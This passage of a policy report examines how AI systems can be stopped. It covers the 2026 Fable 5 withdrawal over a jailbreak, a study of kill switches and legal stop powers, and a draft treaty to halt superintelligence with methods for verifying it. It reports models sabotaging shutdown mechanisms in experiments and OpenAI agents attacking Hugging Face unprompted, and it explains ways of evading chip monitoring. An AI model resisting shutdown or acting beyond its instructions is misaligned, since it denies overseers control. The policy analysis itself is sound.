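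A court order could matter much more than the penalties. OpenAI can rewrite its policy whenever it likes, but it would need a judge's permission to change an order. A judge could also require evidence before letting it resume a dangerous kind of test. No court has yet ruled on the allegations, and the case could take years. By comparison, OpenAI released two new versions of Astra in about three months.

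## The withdrawal of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in June 2026, and the law of ordering a stop

A government can act much faster than a court. On 12 June 2026, the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to cut off foreign nationals from its two most capable models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. Within hours, the company withdrew both models from everyone, including Americans. Fable 5 returned to the public on 1 July. No American law sets out when the government may stop an AI model, so the department used its powers over exports.

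### Release, withdrawal and return

Fable 5 and Mythos 5 are the same model with different safeguards. Anthropic gave Mythos 5, which has fewer safeguards, to a small group of organisations that defend computer systems or run infrastructure. It released Fable 5 to the public on 9 June with classifiers, programs that check each request. If a request touched on cybersecurity, biology or chemistry, a weaker model answered it. The American and British governments both reviewed Fable 5 before its release, according to the think tank CEPA.

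The Commerce Department's letter arrived at 5:21 p.m. on a Friday, and HSF Kramer's *License to Model* (2026) reports that Anthropic had 90 minutes to comply. The order covered foreigners inside and outside the United States, including Anthropic's own employees. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company could not reliably check users' nationality in real time, so it switched the models off for everyone. It also asked Amazon's cloud business to revoke access for "all users in all regions", LBC reported. Older models such as Claude Opus 4.8 stayed available.

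The government was worried about a jailbreak, a way of getting past a model's safeguards. Enterprise AI World's *Anthropic Enables the Redeployment of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* traces the order to a report by Amazon researchers who had found one. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the letter gave no details and the company had received only verbal evidence.

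Anthropic objected that the jailbreak amounted to asking Fable 5 to read a particular codebase and fix its flaws. In the demonstration Anthropic reviewed, the model had found a few minor, known vulnerabilities. The company said other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could do the same without a jailbreak, and that nobody had shown it a jailbreak that led to harm. It also argued that no developer can block every jailbreak, so applying the same standard to all of them would "essentially halt all new model deployments".

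The export lawyer Loveless makes the best case for the government in *Two Export-Control Readings of the Fable 5 Suspension*. If officials thought a jailbreak could give foreigners hacking abilities, the cautious course was to stop access first and settle the technical questions later. But stopping one model prevents only the harm that people could not do with another. If Anthropic was right about GPT-5.5, attackers lost very little. Anthropic had an obvious interest in making that claim, and the government published no evidence that would let outsiders check it.

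The government eased its restrictions on Mythos 5 in late June and lifted the remaining controls on both models on 30 June. By then Anthropic had trained a new classifier that blocked the demonstrated jailbreak, and Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said officials had worked with the company to "analyze and approve Fable 5". Blocking the jailbreak was a sensible condition for restoring access, because it addressed the stated danger and was testable. But nobody had announced that condition when the models were withdrawn, so users could not tell whether they would wait days or months.

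Fable 5 was available to hundreds of millions of people, by Anthropic's count. Most users could switch to Opus 4.8 or a competitor's model, and few businesses can have come to depend on Fable 5 after three days. The same order would have done much more damage a year later, as the Collingridge dilemma predicts. The organisations using Mythos 5 to find holes in their own systems probably lost more, because they had been given it for abilities withheld from the public version.

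OpenAI also delayed its GPT-5.6 model that month, under protest, at the government's request, and released it in July. The government had only voluntary agreements with the company and no order to enforce.

### The disputed legal basis

The government has not published the order or its legal basis. According to Just Security, the basis was most likely the Export Control Reform Act of 2018. This law lets the Commerce Department tell a company by private letter that it needs a licence for an activity that may involve the development of weapons of mass destruction. The department has used such letters fairly regularly to control sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to China. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* calls the order the first known use of export controls of its kind.

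Export rules cover the "release" of technology to foreigners, and lawyers disagree about whether using a model counts. Users receive the model's answers, but its weights stay on the company's servers. Someone could train a rough copy on enough of those answers, but an essay on the Harvard Law Review's blog expresses doubt that this makes access a release. Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, found the legal authority plausible but the facts unclear.

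The order was also hard to reconcile with the government's stated policy. A week earlier, President Trump had signed an executive order asking officials to design a voluntary system under which companies could show the government new models up to 30 days before giving them to other partners. The executive order stated that nothing in that part of it authorised compulsory licensing. R Street Institute's *The Fable Fiasco* argues that the later order imposed the compulsory licensing the president had ruled out.

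Anthropic was already in court with the administration. In February, Trump had told federal agencies to stop using its models after it refused to drop contract terms against domestic surveillance and autonomous weapons. The dispute does not prove the June order was retaliation, but officials could not easily dispel that suspicion while keeping their reasons secret.

### Perez's four dimensions of a stop

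Perez, a law professor, uses the case to argue that "kill switch" is a misleading term, because a switch is useless unless somebody has the authority, evidence and willingness to use it. In February 2026, a man fell on an escalator at a station near Boston and his shirt tightened around his throat. Riders passed him for more than 20 minutes without pressing the marked stop button, and he died ten days later.

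Perez analyses any stop along four dimensions, and the government and Anthropic had trouble with all of them in June:

- **What can be interrupted**, how quickly, and with what side effects. Anthropic could cut access within hours, but it could not do so by nationality.
- **Who may interrupt it.** The Commerce Department had authority over exports, which it stretched to cover a worldwide service.
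- **What evidence is enough.** The government acted on a demonstrated jailbreak, while Anthropic thought it should have to show a serious danger.
- **Whose knowledge counts.** Government reviewers, Amazon's researchers and Anthropic's testers had all examined the model, but no procedure settled whose judgement should prevail.

Machines get harder to stop as they become more complicated. Cutting the power to a chemical plant may cause the explosion the shutdown was meant to prevent, so operators have to shut the plant down in a set order. On a railway, stopping one train endangers it unless someone also stops the train behind it.

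AI agents combine these difficulties. Perez lists six places where someone could interrupt an agent: the model, its connections to tools and services, the server running the agent's program, the servers running the model, the chips, and the power supply. Different companies often control them. If the provider cuts off access to the model, the agent's program may still carry out instructions it has already received. Cutting the power does not recall a payment or an email that the agent has already sent.

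An agent may also resist being stopped. Perez cites experiments by Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues in which some models sabotaged a shutdown mechanism in up to 97% of runs, even when told to allow the shutdown. In a benchmark built from ordinary, harmless situations, the rate of resistance was only about 16%. Agents can also be too obedient. One shut itself down and deleted its files because a stranger had changed his display name to match the owner's. A stop command therefore needs proof of who sent it, and the agent should not have access to the means of enforcing it.

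### What 1,213 incidents show about missing stops

Perez also tried to measure how often anyone stops a harmful AI system, using the AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of reported harms and near misses. Two language models, Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's Codex, independently coded the same 1,400 incidents. Perez resolved their disagreements using a procedure fixed beforehand, and judged many of the difficult cases personally. Excluding incidents in which AI was incidental to the harm left 1,213.

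In 972 of these, about 80%, nothing stopped the system. Of the 241 stops, companies and other private bodies made 76, government agencies ordered 58 and courts ordered 41. Platforms or cloud providers cut off another 34. The remaining 32 were technical cut-offs inside the system, the closest thing to a kill switch.

The study then asked what could have stopped the other 972 systems. In 340 cases somebody had an available means and did not use it. In the remaining 632 a stop was possible but something was missing, and Perez classified the missing element as legal authority in 506 cases and technology in 126. The balance depended heavily on the harm:

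| Type of harm | Cases | Legal authority missing | Technology missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Economic | 139 | 92% | 8% |
| Societal | 143 | 90% | 10% |
| Informational | 286 | 83% | 17% |
| Physical | 64 | 20% | 80% |

In 30 of the 35 cases involving largely autonomous systems, mostly vehicles and robots, the missing element was also technology. Only two of the 1,213 incidents involved a system resisting a stop, one of them a driverless taxi that pulled away from a police officer in 2022. The records end in May 2026, before OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face.

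The 80% figure is a poor estimate of how often AI goes unstopped, because a database of harms will miss many of the systems that someone switched off before they hurt anybody. The study's line between a stop and a late response is also hard to follow. Uber's suspension of self-driving tests after one of its cars killed a pedestrian counts as a stop, but a shopping mall's decision to dock its security robots days after one hit a child does not.

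The finding that law is usually the missing element is even less reliable. The coding rules automatically classified the spread of deepfakes and similar AI-made content as a legal gap, on the grounds that victims mainly lacked a right to have it removed. Both language models cited this rule in 249 of the 506 legal cases. If those 249 counted as technical gaps instead, the legal share would fall from 80% to 41%. Perez acknowledges that the finding depends heavily on this rule.

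The two models that coded the incidents initially agreed only 60% of the time on whether a stop was feasible. When Perez rechecked 24 mostly difficult incidents on which the models had agreed, the coding of five needed changing. The results for physical harm and autonomous systems depend much less on the deepfake rule, so they are probably more useful to regulators, though they come from a few dozen cases.

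### What current law allows

Perez surveyed forty laws, standards, international agreements and company policies on AI, and found binding stop provisions in seven. These are the EU's AI Act, two Korean laws, two sets of Chinese rules, Vietnam's AI law and a Californian law on labelling AI content. Only the EU's act, Vietnam's law and the older of the two Korean laws provide for stopping a system in operation. The others mostly let someone suspend a service or end its use.

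| Law | Who can stop a running system | When | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | The organisation using it, and the person it assigns to oversee it | The user has reason to think it presents a risk | Duties postponed to 2027 and 2028 |
| Korea, Framework Act on Intelligent Informatization | The head of any central government agency can require it | To prevent imminent harm to life or body | In force |
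| Vietnam, Law on Artificial Intelligence | Developers and providers; state agencies can require it | A serious incident | In force since March 2026 |
| US, AI Kill Switch Act | The Secretary of Homeland Security could order it | A defined incident has occurred | Bill |

Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires high-risk systems, such as those used in hiring, to have "a 'stop' button or a similar procedure" that halts them in a safe state. It does not define a safe state for an AI system, and no public authority may press the button. Under a separate rule, the organisation using a system must suspend it if it may present a risk. But that organisation often cannot inspect the model and must rely on what the provider says about it.

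National regulators in Europe can order companies to withdraw or recall a dangerous system, normally within 15 working days. The European Commission can require the same for a general-purpose model, with fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. These powers could keep a bad product off the market, but a deadline of 15 working days is too long to stop an attack that lasts a weekend.

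The stop-button duty does not apply yet. It was due to start in August 2026 for most high-risk uses, but an amendment that took effect in July postponed the high-risk duties to 2 December 2027, or to 2 August 2028 for AI built into products already covered by their own safety laws. The National Law Review reported the new dates in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026).

Korea has the most direct emergency shutdown rule in force. Anyone who receives a request must comply unless they have good cause not to. Perez doubts it would work in a real emergency, because dozens of agency heads could each make the request and none has a dedicated team for it.

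American states have concentrated on reporting. Laws in California and New York require large developers to report critical safety incidents, including some in which a model deceives its developer to get around controls. Neither law gives the office that receives the reports the power to interrupt the model.

### The AI Kill Switch Act

Two members of Congress, the Democrat Ted Lieu and the Republican Nathaniel Moran, proposed such a power on 23 July, two days after OpenAI disclosed the attack on Hugging Face. Their bill would require developers of the most powerful systems to keep the ability to "throttle, suspend, or shut them down" (Lieu, *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch for AI*, 2026). Homeland Security could order developers to use it in a "loss-of-control scenario". *AI ‘kill switch’ bill floated by US House lawmakers* (Rozen, 2026) reports that this means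 a model taking a risky action its developer did not intend.

The bill contains more safeguards than its name suggests. Developers would have to be able to suspend a single account or pattern of use as well as the whole system, and to preserve the weights and records when they stop. A company could ask for reconsideration within 48 hours, get an answer within five days, and then go to a federal appeals court, but it would have to obey the order in the meantime.

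The bill would have helped little in either case that summer. In June no incident had occurred, so the government would still have needed another legal basis for acting on the jailbreak. In July, officials would not have known which company to send an order to until the attack was over. The bill also sets no expiry date for an order and no conditions for resuming. It will lapse when the current Congress ends in early January 2027 unless both houses pass it first.

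### Wrongful stops and missing powers

A regulator who waits for proof may act too late. The FAA, the American aviation regulator, let the Boeing 737 MAX keep flying after a crash in October 2018. A second crash killed 157 people the following March. The agency grounded the aircraft three days later, two days after China had grounded it and before investigators had established the cause. It let the planes fly again only after Boeing had changed the software and regulators had approved the fix and new pilot training.

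Stopping can also do serious harm. In 2013, firefighters in Quebec put out a fire on a parked oil train and shut down its locomotive, as railway instructions directed. This cut the air supply to the brakes, and the train rolled into the town of Lac-Mégantic and killed 47 people. A hospital or water company that relied on an AI model could face a similar danger if the model was withdrawn with 90 minutes' notice, so Perez wants essential services to be able to run at a minimum level without it.

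The economic costs of a stop can outlast it. After the Deepwater Horizon oil spill in 2010, the US government halted deepwater drilling for six months. A judge blocked the halt because officials had assumed that every rig was as dangerous as the one that failed. The government then issued another order that did much the same thing. Rigs left the Gulf of Mexico, and two drilling companies later went bankrupt, though the spill itself and the safety rules that followed may have contributed.

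Suppose failing to stop a real danger does 100 times as much harm as a needless shutdown. A shutdown is then worth ordering whenever the chance of danger is above 1%. But officials who act at a 2% chance will be wrong 49 times out of 50. Emergency powers over AI will therefore lead to many needless shutdowns even if officials use them well, so the law should make each one do as little harm as possible.

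Perez's proposals would do much of this. An emergency order would name the activity to be stopped, give reasons, limit disruption to other users and expire after a short period unless officials made a fresh case for renewing it. It would also state the conditions for resuming work and who would certify that they had been met, and companies could get a prompt review. Under such rules, the government could still have acted on 12 June with the evidence it had, but it would have needed a better case to keep the models withdrawn for 18 days.

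The government also lacked a narrower remedy. Rasser (2026), in *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down*, complains that officials have only blunt tools and no trusted process for evaluating these risks. Anthropic could already send cybersecurity questions to a weaker model, so an order to block the disputed technique, or all work on software flaws, might have removed most of the danger while leaving Fable 5 available for everything else. Such an order would not work for models with public weights, because the company does not control every copy.

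## A treaty to halt AI development, and how the option could be lost

Some researchers want governments to agree in advance that nobody will train a dangerous model, because no government can stop every copy of a model once its weights are public. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) is the most detailed plan, a draft treaty by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American research group. They believe that superintelligence would probably cause human extinction if companies built it with current methods. The October 2025 statement on superintelligence called for a ban without describing how it would work, and the draft treaty fills in most of the details.

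### What the draft treaty would require

The United States and China would lead the treaty through a two-member council that decides by consensus, and other countries would join later. A technical body would run inspections and update the rules, but either council member could veto its decisions.

The treaty limits training with compute thresholds. These are measured in FLOP, the number of arithmetic operations a training run uses.

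| Training run | Rule |
|---|---|
| Up to 10²² FLOP | No approval needed |
| 10²² to 10²⁴ FLOP | American and Chinese inspectors at the site must both approve it, and it may use only listed techniques |
| More than 10²⁴ FLOP | Prohibited |
| More than 10²³ FLOP of further training on an existing model | Prohibited |

The upper limit is below what developers already use. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model with open weights, took about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train, and MIRI's *Summary* (2026) cites an estimate that about 30 models had passed 10²⁵ FLOP by 2025. New general-purpose models would therefore have to be trained with less compute than many existing ones, though the technical body could make exceptions for uses such as medicine and self-driving cars.

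Countries would enforce these limits by controlling AI chips. The draft measures computing power in units of the H100, an AI chip made by Nvidia. Within 120 days, each country would have to place every group of chips more powerful than 16 H100s, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, in a declared, monitored facility. Large data centres could stay where they are and keep their private owners, but smaller groups of chips might have to move.

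Inspectors would also track each new AI chip from the factory to a monitored site, and a factory they could not monitor would have to stop making AI chips. Countries outside the treaty would normally be unable to buy the chips.

The treaty would also restrict research that makes general-purpose AI much more capable or much cheaper to train. It would restrict research on better AI chips and on ways to spread training across many small sites. Work on particular applications, such as drug discovery, could continue.

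A country accused of a violation would have five days to respond. The council could then demand more monitoring, take away chips or call for sanctions. As a last resort, the treaty would allow cyber or military attacks on facilities developing superintelligence. A country could leave with 12 months' notice. During that time, the other countries could try to make sure it did not keep the means to build superintelligence.

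Scher and colleagues think the halt might have to last for decades. They list possible conditions for restarting development, including years of proven success in making AI systems safe, agreement among experts that the methods work, and strong controls on misuse. The council would have to agree to any fundamental change, so either the United States or China could keep the halt in place even if the other thought it should end.

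### Why it limits training and not inference

In *The Closing Window*, Barnett (2026) estimates that training a frontier model may take 10,000 to 100,000 chips, while a few chips can run the finished model. Inspectors have a reasonable chance of finding the large data centres that training needs. A treaty that doesn't restrict running finished models also lets people keep using existing AI services, which makes it easier to accept.

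Chips that train a large model together must exchange far more data than chips that answer users' questions. Inspectors could therefore restrict training by allowing only slow cables between small groups of chips. The chips could still run existing models but could not efficiently train a large new one.

This approach assumes that existing models are safe to run. In August 2025, Scher and colleagues did not think it obvious that any model could do enough AI research to bring superintelligence much closer. The assumption is much weaker now, because METR considers it plausible that by July 2026 Anthropic's models had passed the company's early warning threshold for automating AI research. If a model can do this research, inspectors need to know what people are using it for, even when it runs on a small group of chips. A treaty signed today would probably have to restrict some inference as well.

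### What inspectors can check now, and what is missing

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes six largely independent ways for countries to check each other's compliance. Three rely on people: whistleblowers, staff interviews, and intelligence agencies. Countries could use these with little preparation. The other three rely on hardware, and engineers still have to build or test much of it.

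| Method | Ready? | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Inspectors visit data centres and count chips | Yes | Needs access, and owners can fake equipment |
| Whistleblowers, interviews and intelligence | Mostly | Depends on how many people know, and whether they talk |
| Timing a chip's replies to servers in known places | Within about a year | Cannot follow chips in transit or storage |
| Devices that record data passing between chips, or their power use | No | Nobody has shown that they resist determined cheating |
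| Features inside chips that log their work | No | A country may not trust chips designed by a rival |

The timing method works because no signal travels faster than light, so a chip that answers a server quickly must be near it. In *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, Avellar and Grunewald (2026) include it among ten checks that the American government or chip exporters could introduce in about a year. They rate physical inspections as highly effective but expensive. Inspectors can also be deceived. In 2026, American prosecutors accused three men linked to the server company Super Micro of conspiring to smuggle chips to China. The men allegedly showed inspectors replica servers with copied serial numbers, and one allegedly posed as an assistant from a local law firm.

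*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) concluded that most verification methods needed years of development, but that physical access could often take the place of missing technology. The simplest fallback is to switch the chips off and have inspectors confirm that they stay off. This would work today, but nobody could use the chips for anything.

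None of these checks helps with a data centre that inspectors don't know about. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, examined how small a site must be to look like an ordinary building. The last column of the table shows how long each site would take to exceed the limit of 10²⁴ FLOP, based on the draft treaty's assumptions about chip speed.

| Size in H100s | What outsiders could notice | Time to reach 10²⁴ FLOP |
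|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | Large cooling equipment, usually visible to satellites | 28 hours |
| 1,000 | Cooling equipment like that of a hotel or hospital | 12 days |
| 100 | Almost nothing; it fits in a 12-metre container | 4 months |
| 16 | Almost nothing; the treaty allows it | 2 years |

Koopmanschap and Barten think outsiders could not rule out a site as large as 10,000 to 100,000 H100 chips if its owner deliberately hid it. Of the 20.2 million AI chips in their data, researchers had traced 15.7 million to an owner, and Koopmanschap and Barten expect roughly a million to remain unaccounted for after further work.

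A country could probably break the treaty's training limit without being detected by satellite. A single violation would not necessarily be dangerous, because Scher and colleagues set the limit below the level they consider risky. The violator would also need engineers, electricity and a supply of chips, any of which could expose the project.

### Why research is harder to monitor than chips

AI improves through better methods as well as more computation, so a limit on chips alone would not stop progress. Researchers also need far fewer chips to test an idea than to train a frontier model. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) cites a study of the new methods behind two leading models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, which found that researchers had developed about half of them with less computing power than eight H100 chips provide. Scher knows of no way to find every group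 of chips that small.

Many ideas that work on a small scale fail on a large one, so researchers who wanted to know whether a forbidden method worked would at some point need more chips. Larger experiments are easier to detect. Perhaps only tens of thousands of people can advance frontier AI, so governments could also interview many of them and offer rewards to whistleblowers. America's financial regulator has paid informants more than $2 billion since 2010 under a similar scheme.

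Scher lists 28 possible methods and considers whistleblowers and intelligence gathering the best for finding secret projects. For laboratories that inspectors already know about, he prefers automatic checks of their code and of what they ask AI models to do. He guesses that banning the research would reduce it to 1–10% of its earlier level, though he calls this figure speculative. Even 1% could matter if the best researchers were doing it.

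AI systems that do research would make most of these methods less useful. A secret project would then need chips and a capable model but few people, so there would be fewer potential whistleblowers.

### How governments could lose the option

Barnett, who also co-wrote the draft treaty, identifies 15 developments that could make such a halt impossible later. He sorts them into four groups and judges how hard each development would be to undo. (He is not the Matthew Barnett who argued against a pause in 2023.)

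| Group | Reversible | Difficult to reverse | Almost impossible to reverse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control of hardware | Owners learn to defeat chip monitoring | Governments can't track existing chips; they can't track new ones | None |
| Training thresholds | None | Training spreads across small sites; research restrictions fail | Training becomes more efficient; new methods need less computation |
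| Dangerous models | None | None | Someone trains one; its weights get out; one that can spread by itself gets out |
| Politics | AI companies gain influence; states refuse inspections; nobody will punish violations | Society depends on AI; power shifts among countries | None |

These are one researcher's judgements rather than measurements, but the pattern is plausible. A government can change its mind about inspections, but a training method can't be made secret again once it has been published.

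Any fixed threshold on training computation becomes weaker as training becomes more efficient. Barnett cites estimates that the computation needed to reach a given capability falls by a factor of between 3 and 60 each year. After two years, a developer who stayed within the threshold could reach capabilities that once took 9 times as much computation if the factor is 3, or 3,600 times as much if it is 60.

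At the slower rate of progress, a training run at the draft treaty's limit of 10²⁴ FLOP could match one that previously took 9 × 10²⁴ FLOP. At the faster rate, it could match one that took 3.6 × 10²⁷, and governments would have to lower the limit to about 2.8 × 10²⁰ FLOP to keep it equally strict. 16 H100s can reach that in five hours, so inspectors would have to monitor groups of chips that they cannot find. The research restrictions are meant to prevent this, which means that the compute limit depends on the part of the treaty that is hardest to verify.

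Barnett thinks nobody will be able to tell in advance when a halt becomes impossible. He wants governments to start tracking chips, keep chip production concentrated in a few places, develop ways to monitor chips, require companies to report what their models can do, and share information with rivals. None of this would stop AI development. By the logic of option value, measures like these that impose little burden are worth taking even for someone who doubts that a halt will ever be necessary. Some would be more burdensome, such as Barnett's suggestion to limit direct sales of chips to small buyers, who would have to rent computing power from large companies instead.

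### Why nobody can recall a model's weights

A company can delete a model's weights, but it can't prove to a rival government that no copy remains. The weights of the largest open models take up only about a terabyte, which fits on an ordinary portable drive. Normal training also puts copies on many chips and saves the model repeatedly. Even a complete log of authorised copies would not rule out a secret copy, which the developer would be best placed to make. Barnett calls verified deletion an unsolved problem.

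Published weights are even harder to control, because thousands of strangers may have downloaded them. Their developer cannot cut off access the way Anthropic did with Fable 5. The draft treaty accepts that people will keep using existing open models and aims only to stop anyone from substantially improving them.

Scher estimated that the open-source community was perhaps several months behind the frontier in 2026. If this gap persists, a government that waits until a closed model is clearly dangerous may have only those months to prevent the release of an open model with similar abilities.

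### Objections to the treaty

Monitoring would be intrusive. Inspectors would examine training code and data, interview researchers and track where they worked. The limit of 16 H100s is about what a well-funded university laboratory has, so the rules would affect far more than the big companies. Scher acknowledges that governments could misuse these powers for political repression or to suppress legitimate research, and suggests that software could do most of the checking and refer only suspicious cases to people. This would protect trade secrets and privacy to some extent, but officials would still decide which research was forbidden.

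The treaty would also give two governments a great deal of power over everyone else's technology. Scher and colleagues reply that the present course is worse, because between one and ten people might end up controlling a superintelligence. That reply is strong for someone who expects superintelligence soon, but anyone who doesn't would see the treaty as creating a definite concentration of power to prevent a speculative one. In either case, the council's voting rule is a problem because short-notice inspections of suspected sites require consensus, so the United States and China could each block an inspection of its own territory.

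States may refuse to take part. Scher and colleagues estimate that a pause by the United States alone would gain about six months before a Chinese company caught up, and that a pause by both countries would gain perhaps a couple of years if nobody else joined. They admit that neither government is worried enough to agree to a halt, but expect this to change if leaders come to understand the risk. That could happen, but the treaty's supporters cannot bring it about by improving the technical details.

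Military sites may be the hardest to include. The draft would allow more automatic monitoring and fewer foreign inspectors at these sites, which makes the treaty easier to sign but also makes cheating easier. Barnett suggests that satellite images, electricity supplies and purchase records could partly replace inspections. These might show that a base has AI chips, but much less about what the chips are doing.

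Another objection is that governments can realistically regulate only dangerous uses of AI, such as hacking or making weapons, and should leave development alone. The law treats most general-purpose tools this way, and this approach would preserve far more of AI's benefits than a halt. It works fairly well while a company runs the model and can block dangerous requests, but badly for models with open weights, because users can remove the safeguards. It also assumes that a person chooses the harmful use, but OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July 2026 without anyone asking them to. Scher and colleagues add that developers cannot reliably predict a model's capabilities before training it.

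### How far the nuclear comparison holds

The draft treaty borrows heavily from arms control. Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which has 191 members, international inspectors monitor more than 700 nuclear facilities with about 1,400 cameras and 23,000 seals. The United States and the Soviet Union accepted inspections of each other's missile sites even though neither trusted the other. In 1974 they also agreed to limit underground nuclear tests to 150 kilotons, a numerical cap much like a compute threshold.

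The comparison with nuclear weapons is strongest for hardware. Training frontier AI requires advanced chips, just as building nuclear weapons requires enriched uranium or plutonium, which are difficult to make. One Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes nearly all of the most advanced chips, and one Dutch company, ASML, makes the machines needed to produce them. Inspectors could therefore monitor a small number of factories.

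The comparison with nuclear controls is much weaker for trained AI models. Unlike a warhead, a model can be copied by downloading a file. The computing power needed to train a model of a given ability also falls by two-thirds every year, while the amount of uranium needed for a bomb does not. Most AI chips also do ordinary commercial work, so a halt would affect many more businesses than nuclear controls do.

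People generally credit the Non-Proliferation Treaty with limiting the spread of nuclear weapons, even though India, Pakistan, Israel and North Korea acquired them. Scher and colleagues think a single superintelligence anywhere could be as dangerous as a large nuclear war, so their treaty would have to prevent every attempt to build one. They acknowledge that past treaties show such measures are politically possible but don't show that they would work for AI.

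Time may be the biggest difference between nuclear arms control and a treaty on AI. The START treaty of 1991, which cut American and Soviet nuclear arsenals, took nine years of intermittent negotiation. If AI training efficiency tripled every year for nine years, a limit on training computation proposed at the start of negotiations would end up permitting models that would originally have required nearly 20,000 times that limit.

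### Steps by the United States, China and the UN

MIRI expects governments to approach a treaty in stages. The United States and China would first promise not to use AI for purposes such as attacks on vital infrastructure and begin tracking their own chips. They would then set up secure channels between officials and notify each other of major training runs. Binding limits would come later.

The United States and China took a small step of this kind in September 2026. After a summit in Washington, Presidents Trump and Xi agreed to create a channel for communicating about AI incidents and scheduled talks on AI for November (Wu 2026, *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety*). The channel could help if one country's AI agents attacked the other's computers and each side had to work out whether the attack was deliberate. But the announced agreement does not limit training or require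 either country to declare its chips.

At a summit on AI safety in Barbados on 23 November, the UN secretary-general, António Guterres, called on countries to develop a framework for managing AI risks within a year, with independent oversight. He suggested countries could start with agreed safety measures, a testing regime and basic requirements for oversight, according to The Express Tribune's *UN chief calls for AI risk management framework within a year* (2026). This is much less than a halt, but independent testing would help governments decide whether they needed one.

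Participants in the summit also proposed shared regional pools of AI chips to give more countries access to computing power, according to Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026). Spreading chips across more countries could make a later halt harder to verify, though a few shared data centres would be much easier to monitor than the same number of chips sold to thousands of buyers.
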